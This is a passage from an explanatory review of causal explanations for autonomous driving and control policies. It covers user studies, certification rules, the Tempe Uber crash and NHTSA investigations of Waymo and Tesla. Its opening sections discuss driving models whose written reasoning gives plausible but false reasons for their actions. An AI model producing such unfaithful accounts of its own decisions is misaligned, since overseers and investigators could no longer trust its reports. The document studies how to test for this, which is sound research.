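The images account for most of the braking and the text for about 15%, so this model is unfaithful by the strict definition. A faithful model would brake at 3.0 throughout the left column and not at all in the right. Many engineers would prefer the unfaithful model, because a faithful one would drive at a visible pedestrian whenever its text was wrong.

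However, the text can be correct without causing the action, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without producing it. Critics and defenders can both ask that the text stay correct when one possible cause is removed and the others remain. To test this, an experimenter would choose scenes with at least two possible causes, such as a pedestrian and a braking car ahead, and erase each in turn, whether or not the text had named it. If erasing the car ahead stops the policy from braking and erasing the pedestrian doesn't, the original text should have cited the car ahead. The experimenter would also erase irrelevant objects of similar size to check that the editing itself doesn't change the path.

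A developer who claims that the reasoning controls the car would still need to test this by editing the reasoning text. The test should compare the resulting path with the one the same model plans when the scene calls for the new decision, and record both the direction and the size of the change. The developer and anyone disputing the claim would both have to set the passing score before the first run, as Trinh and colleagues did. They would also have to include scenes where the images leave the decision open, since the text is most likely to affect the path there.

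## Do people predict the machine better with a causal explanation?

An explanation can correctly state why a car braked without helping a passenger predict what the car will do next. The passenger may misunderstand it, or apply it to situations it doesn't fit. Finding out whether causal explanations make a policy easier to predict therefore requires experiments with people.

In the usual experiment, participants watch a machine act, with or without explanations. They then predict its next action in new situations, and the experimenter counts how often they are right. As with surrogate models, the choice of situations matters, because a test limited to ordinary driving could give a high score to people who wrongly believe that the car with the dashboard light brakes for pedestrians.

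### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Many researchers instead ask participants how satisfying an explanation is or how much they trust the machine. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these ratings show people's opinions rather than whether the explanation works for a given problem. Moreover, greater trust is an improvement only if the machine warrants it.

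In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how far ratings and performance can diverge. They trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal, such as eating dots or staying alive. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

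| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants' accuracy did not correlate with how well they said they understood each type of explanation or how easy they said it made the task. With the sentence about the next action, more confident participants were right less often. The most popular answer with the saliency maps was wrong for all four goals. The most useful explanation was the video, which shows what the agent does without stating any cause.

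In other experiments, explanations affected people's predictions differently from their satisfaction, trust or confidence. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving predictions, and another, by Wang and Yin, in which they improved predictions without reliably raising confidence. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), explanations helped people predict an AI system's decisions. Participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations improved accuracy only slightly more. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) tested explanations of an image classifier and found no significant improvement from counterfactuals over a control group (p = 0.26).

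### Forecasting a StarCraft agent

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models, which trace an action through a causal graph to the agent's rewards, on 120 people recruited online. Participants first learned to recognise the actions of an agent that plays StarCraft II. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. Finally, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these clips, a causal chain they had already seen could explain the action, while the other four required them to combine chains.

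There were four groups of 30 participants. One group received no explanations, and another received a non-causal baseline that named a variable the action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one group in an abstract version and the other in a detailed version that added the game's low-level actions to the graph. Participants earned two points for a correct prediction and one for answering "I don't know". The last column comes from a second scoring by Madumal and colleagues, which counted only correct answers.

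| Explanation | Mean score (maximum 16) | Correct forecasts out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The abstract causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the relevant-variable baseline (p = 0.034). The gain over no explanation was about 1.2 correct answers out of eight (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 2.1). The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline, so the extra causal detail did not help. Participants did slightly worse on the clips that required combining chains, which better test whether they understood the agent.

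Participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it was, and none of these trust ratings differed significantly between the groups. People given the abstract causal explanations could predict the agent better but did not rate it as significantly more predictable. They also did not report understanding it significantly better, although they found the explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player, in which case participants were right not to trust it more.

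This is good evidence that an explanation based on a causal model can help people predict what an agent will do, at least in a simplified game, but weaker evidence that the causal content was responsible. The causal explanations also stated the agent's goal, such as destroying more units, and contrasted the chosen action with the alternative. The relevant-variable explanations were sparser, so a non-causal text that stated the goal might have worked just as well.

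### Comparisons with other kinds of explanation

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared their CausalXRL graphs with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. Eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, each under both conditions. In one condition, they saw a causal graph for the current state of the game. In the other, they saw SHAP values and could look back at earlier states. All eight were right with the graph, compared with four in the other condition.

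The four people whose answers differed between conditions all did better with the graph. If the graph made no difference, a split this one-sided, in either direction, would still occur one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The conditions also differed in format and in whether participants could look back, so the result cannot be attributed to causal content alone. The graph was sometimes hard to read. Two negative arrows, from heavy units to ranged units and back, represented a trade-off in production, but one expert took them for a contradiction until the experimenter helped.

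*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) compared different kinds of written explanation. Participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, and predicted again. Text based on a surrogate model of the policy led to more correct predictions than text based only on the agent's state, text from a template, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, depending on the comparison, and did not differ significantly from the odds with explanations by human experts. The improvement therefore did not come only from having something to read. But a surrogate can improve predictions by capturing correlations in the policy's behaviour, so this result supports informative explanations in general rather than causal ones in particular.

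### Explaining a car by its purpose

In driving, the evidence consists mostly of ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues evaluated CEMA, which explains a car's manoeuvres by simulating other ways the traffic could have developed. They had 54 people explain four animated driving scenes in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations mixed with the best human ones.

CEMA's explanations scored about as well as the human ones, and significantly better when the survey did not highlight them in bold. People who answered the trust questions after reading explanations trusted automated vehicles slightly more than those who answered before. CEMA probably did not cause this difference, because each participant rated 10 explanations per scene from a pool of 30, and only five of the 30 came from CEMA. Typically, fewer than two of the 10 would be CEMA's. People who rated CEMA highly also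 reported more trust, but they may have been more trusting to begin with. The study did not ask participants to predict what the vehicle would do, so it does not show whether a passenger could use CEMA's answers to anticipate the next lane change.

A larger study, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of explaining the same manoeuvre. If a car stops at a crossing, an explanation by purpose is that it stopped to let the pedestrians cross. A mechanistic explanation is that it stopped because pedestrians were on the crossing. A counterfactual explanation is that it would have kept going if the crossing had been empty. The researchers asked 54 people for explanations of each type in 14 animated scenes, and 382 others rated 986 of those explanations.

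Raters slightly but reliably preferred explanations written in response to the purpose and mechanism prompts over the counterfactual ones. Whatever the prompt, the best predictor of a high rating for quality or trust was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. It made no difference whether the writers believed the car was driving itself or had a human driver.

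Longer explanations also received higher ratings. The counterfactual explanations were the longest, averaging about 25 words, and the preference against them remained when Gyevnar and colleagues controlled for length, so length is unlikely to explain it. Even so, an experiment on causal explanations needs a comparison text of equal length, because participants may otherwise be responding to the extra words.

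Explaining a machine's purpose could plausibly also help people predict what it will do, because goals often stay the same when circumstances change. A driver who wants to get home will take another route if the usual road is closed. But a stated goal helps only if the machine actually pursues it. This study used animations, so there was no learned policy for an explanation to misdescribe. For the car that brakes in response to its dashboard light, "it brakes to protect pedestrians" would probably be a popular explanation even though it would be false.

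### Understanding a model without noticing its mistakes

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula that used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model varied.

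People predicted the model's output best when they saw the two-feature formula, as the researchers expected. This fits Paleja and colleagues' survey result for small decision trees. But people who saw the formula did not follow its good predictions any more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

People who could see the model's formula were also worse at correcting its bad predictions. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment added $700,000 and made the predicted price far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The effect appeared again in a second experiment, which used prices a tenth as high.

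Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved people's estimates and left no significant difference between the visible and hidden models.

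These results distinguish forecasting a model from noticing its mistakes. A person can forecast a model if she knows its rule, but to notice a mistake she must also compare the rule's output with the world when it matters. A passenger who can forecast the brake-light car perfectly still has to notice that a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

The finding is weaker evidence against auditing than against explanations for everyday users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the misleading apartments by reading their own formula, where they could easily see that extra bathrooms would inflate the price. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Reading a policy might likewise help an engineer find faults in advance, even if seeing its rules on a screen would not help a driver. The experiments did not test such engineers, and a price formula is not a causal explanation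 of a control policy.

### An experiment with a planted wrong cause

To settle this question, experimenters would need a policy whose causes they know. They could train one driving policy in a simulator where pedestrians step out only beside a parked van, and a second where vans and pedestrians appear independently. The first could learn to brake for the van. The experimenters would confirm this by adding and removing each object separately, then assign participants to one of the two policies without telling them which. Without the second policy, participants could succeed by assuming that every car brakes for vans.

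Two studies are partial precedents. In the study by Towers and colleagues, one of the Ms. Pacman agents had the goal of losing lives quickly. About half of the answers based on the reward forecast identified it, compared with at most a quarter of those based on saliency maps. The forecast helped because this was the only agent with negative rewards in its forecast. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants looked for the features of the surroundings that had caused an agent to act wrongly. The experiment compared 37 people who received explanations with 33 who received none, so it cannot separate the effect of causal content from the effect of having any explanation.

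The driving experiment would need at least four groups. The first would receive no explanation. The second would read a true causal explanation, such as "The car braked because a van was parked by the crossing. Without the van it would have kept going." The third would read a description of the same length that also mentions the van: "The car braked at a crossing where a van was parked. A pedestrian was stepping out at the time." The fourth would read a plausible but false explanation that gives the pedestrian as the cause. Every scene shown with an explanation would contain both the van and the pedestrian, so participants could not tell from watching alone which one made the car brake.

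Participants would then predict the car's action in four kinds of scene: with both objects, with neither, with only the van and with only the pedestrian. Someone who wrongly believes that the faulty car brakes for pedestrians will be right in the first two and wrong in the last two. The experimenters should score the last two separately, since an overall average would make this person look like they were guessing.

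Forecasts alone would not be enough, given the apartment results. Participants should also say in their own words what, if anything, is wrong with the car, before they see any list of possible faults. In a final set of drives, they should have a brake pedal and no warning that a scene is unusual. The experimenters would record how often participants brake for a pedestrian whom the faulty car is about to ignore, and how often they brake needlessly in the car that has no fault.

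Participants in the studies above watched games and animations or priced apartments, and none flew a drone or worked beside a robot. Safety drivers, drone pilots and robot operators should take part alongside members of the public, and the experimenters should repeat the test with other planted causes in the machines these people use. The groups would also have to be much larger than in the earlier studies of causal graphs. Each would need about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who find the fault.

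If the causal group did better than the matched-description group on the separated scenes and found the fault more often, that would be direct evidence that causal explanations help. If the two groups did equally well and both beat the group with no explanation, the benefit would come from drawing attention to the van, whether or not the text called it a cause. The causal group might also predict the car's behavior correctly but fail to brake in time. The explanation would then be useful to an engineer but would not protect anyone on the road. A second round would replace the handwritten texts with the output of existing explanation methods, because a correct causal explanation can help people only if a method can produce it.

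## What a causal explanation proves to a certifier or investigator

A certifier decides whether a machine may go into service, and an accident investigator works out why one caused harm. Either may receive an explanation such as "the car brakes because it detects a pedestrian", often from a company with a stake in the answer. How much the explanation proves depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it.

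### Four claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a causal explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| This input changed this action in this case | The stored case, rerun on the same network with only that input changed | Yes, if such an experiment backs it |
| It would do so across a stated range | Experiments on cases sampled from the range, or a proof | Partly, for the range someone tested |
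| The policy uses nothing else | A design that blocks every other input, or a proof that covers all of them | Rarely |
| The policy is safe | A limit on acceptable risk, and evidence about the sensors, the responses, the vehicle and the traffic it will meet | No |

An investigator needs one careful experiment to support a causal claim about a single case. If the car brakes in the stored scene but not when an engineer erases the pedestrian and reruns it, the pedestrian caused the car to brake. A driving model's written explanation can't replace the experiment, because such explanations sometimes include causes that don't affect the model's path.

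To extend the claim to a range of cases, such as pedestrians 10 to 60 metres ahead in daylight, the engineer has to either prove the property with a solver or test a sample of cases from that range. If the car brakes in all of 50 randomly chosen scenes, its failure rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), and the result does not apply to conditions outside the range, such as dusk.

More tests of this kind cannot show that the policy uses nothing else, because they vary only the features someone thought to vary. Suppose 20 features of a scene can each be present or absent. Changing them one at a time from a single starting scene covers 21 of about a million combinations. A policy that ignores pedestrians only when the sun is low and the road is wet would pass every test if the starting scene was dry and overcast.

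Sometimes a developer can rule out other inputs by design, as de Haan and colleagues did with their mask in Pong, but that guarantee does not cover the network that turns the image into variables. A guarantee that also covered the network would be very useful to a certifier, because if the policy used only three of the 20 features, eight combinations of those features would cover everything it could respond to.

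A policy that responds to the right causes can still be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at nearly 7 metres per second. The policy still passes every causal test, because the car doesn't brake if the pedestrian is erased, and erasing anything else changes nothing. Such a policy can also fail because its detector misses the pedestrian, or because the software contains a mechanism that nobody tested.

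Safety also depends on how often harm occurs, which takes a great deal of testing to measure directly. To be 95% confident that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death. Developers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

The main UN, European and industry texts for cars and aircraft require evidence that the system is safe enough. A causal explanation can be part of that evidence, but none of these texts requires a policy to depend on the true causes of the right action.

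On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The drafts relied more on these two requirements and on in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A companion set of global rules requires virtual, track and real-world testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

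A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones. A manufacturer might argue that its car avoids pedestrians on city streets because it detects them early enough, brakes hard enough and hands over to a backup if a sensor fails. Causal evidence could support a particular step, such as the assumption that results from dry roads also hold on wet ones. If experiments show that the policy responds to the pedestrian and not to the look of the road surface, the assumption is more credible. The manufacturer would still have to show that the cameras work in rain and the tyres grip wet roads.

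ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an industry specification that extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI components, also calls for an assurance argument, with evidence from the training data, the development process, testing and operation. A manufacturer can use it to build a safety case, but it is not a law.

Explanation has a more definite place in aviation. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, treats explainability and learning assurance as separate subjects in its guidelines on trustworthy AI. Learning assurance concerns the data and the training process. Explainability means giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, and the guidelines set objectives for two audiences:

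- Developers, certifiers and investigators need enough information to approve the system and to analyse incidents. The applicant should therefore record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight.
- Pilots and other users need clear explanations, at the right time and in the right detail, that help them judge whether an output is appropriate. The applicant should also make sure that these explanations are valid.

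Changing an input and measuring the effect on the output would provide good evidence that an explanation is valid, though the guidelines don't prescribe that method. A valid explanation could still show that the system relies on the wrong thing.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It says its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority and covers explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

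The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) described the draft as a process standard, meaning that it governs how developers specify, train and test a system. Developers could follow such a process and still train a car that brakes for its dashboard light instead of the pedestrian, unless a required test presented one without the other. EUROCAE also lists a separate report on the standard's gaps for policies trained by reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

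The AI Act itself contains the broadest duties. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 12 requires automatic logs. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

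These articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act leaves both to their own safety laws, but new rules under those laws must take the requirements into account. Article 108 adds this obligation to aviation law. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, but only for certain listed uses. Someone hit by a self-driving car could not use it to find out why the car failed to brake.

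### The Tempe crash, second by second

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle controlled by Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's recorded data and a playback of its sensor readings from Uber. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses them to trace what each part of the software did.

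The software labelled each detected object, then predicted its path, then adjusted the car's plan. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
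|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it |
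| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, and a plan to slow gradually |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms, so it had programmed the software to withhold braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

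The logged speeds also allow a rough estimate of what earlier braking would have achieved. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left and needed about 40 within those limits. Braking as hard as the road surface allowed would have stopped it in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Braking during the suppressed second would therefore probably have slowed the car considerably, even if it would still have hit her.

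Uber's planner depended on the right cause, since it changed the car's path or speed when it predicted an object would cross the car's path. The system failed because the perception software never labelled the woman a pedestrian and discarded the record of her movement each time it relabelled her, and because the system responded to a recognised emergency by waiting. Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

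The logs also show that the car began to slow before the crash because its route included a right turn at the next junction. It made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the logs, an investigator could easily mistake the drop from nearly 45 to 39 miles per hour for a late reaction to the pedestrian.

The software was only part of the explanation for the crash, and even a faithful explanation of the driving policy could not have revealed the rest. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and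 cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### What an end-to-end policy would have left

If a single network had driven the car, turning sensor readings directly into a planned path, the investigators would still have had the recordings, the speeds, the planned paths and the video of the operator. They would not have had a list of labels, a predicted path for the woman, or an entry marking the start of the suppressed braking, unless the developer had trained the network to produce these outputs too.

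If Uber had kept the exact network, the investigators could have experimented on it. They could have edited the recording to remove the bicycle or add a crosswalk under the woman, or removed the planned turn from the car's route. If the car braked for her only when the bicycle was removed, then the bicycle caused it not to brake in this case. Such an experiment tests the whole computation from the recorded sensor readings to the planned path, while a log only records intermediate results.

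However, each experiment needs a hypothesis and a realistic edit of the recording. The hypotheses came from the Tempe logs, which show the labels changing and the predictions restarting. Few people would guess from the video alone that the software discarded its record of the woman's movement when it gave her a new label. Uber could also tell the NTSB why its software waited for a second, but no designer can explain a delay that a network learned from data.

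A driving model that writes out its reasons would have left one more record. Two seconds before impact, the text might have correctly said that the car was slowing for the coming turn, or it might have given a plausible but false reason, such as a cyclist ahead. Investigators would have had to run the same experiments to find out whether the stated reason was true.

Separate modules do not make everything visible either. The NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but its timeline does not show why the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other. Some faults should be easy to find without logs. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, PBL's post to a system-safety mailing list, argued that a hazard analysis would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories.

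### Waymo's cars and school buses

Regulators now ask manufacturers for records much like those from Tempe, together with an explanation. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle defects, began investigating Waymo's driverless cars after one drove round a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users, and for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation. If the video doesn't make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo has to add views of whatever else in perception or planning influenced the decision.

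NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla with the same date, concerns cars that allegedly ran red lights or entered the wrong lane with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system engaged. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must cover how the system classified signals and signs, whether those classifications were correct, what the system planned to do and what the driver did. NHTSA does not ask the manufacturer in either letter to change one input and rerun the case, so the answers could describe what the system perceived and planned without showing which input caused its behavior.

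Companies can take time to answer regulators, and their answers may stay private. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to submit part of its response, and CBT News reports that Tesla said it had to review thousands of records by hand. A third investigation began in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA again asked for an explanation of the decision-making. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but leaves the answers blank, apparently because the answers are confidential. The regulator may have good evidence in such a case, but outside researchers cannot check it.

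Sometimes basic records are enough to shift attention away from the policy. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that the driver had manually overridden Full Self-Driving before the crash.

In one of the school bus incidents, the important record was a prompt the car sent to a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the prompt was "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB also had video from the bus's cameras, which record passing vehicles.

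This sequence makes the wrong answer a very likely cause, but five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. To test whether the answer caused the car to pass, investigators would have to rerun the scene with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car then waited, they would have established the cause of this incident, but they still wouldn't know why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights, or whether it would have waited if nobody had replied.

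In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update to correct the behaviour, which it said it had finished installing in November. Most of the incidents came after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA wants to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo's explanation of the early incidents could have been correct without covering cases in which a car stops, requests help and receives the wrong answer.
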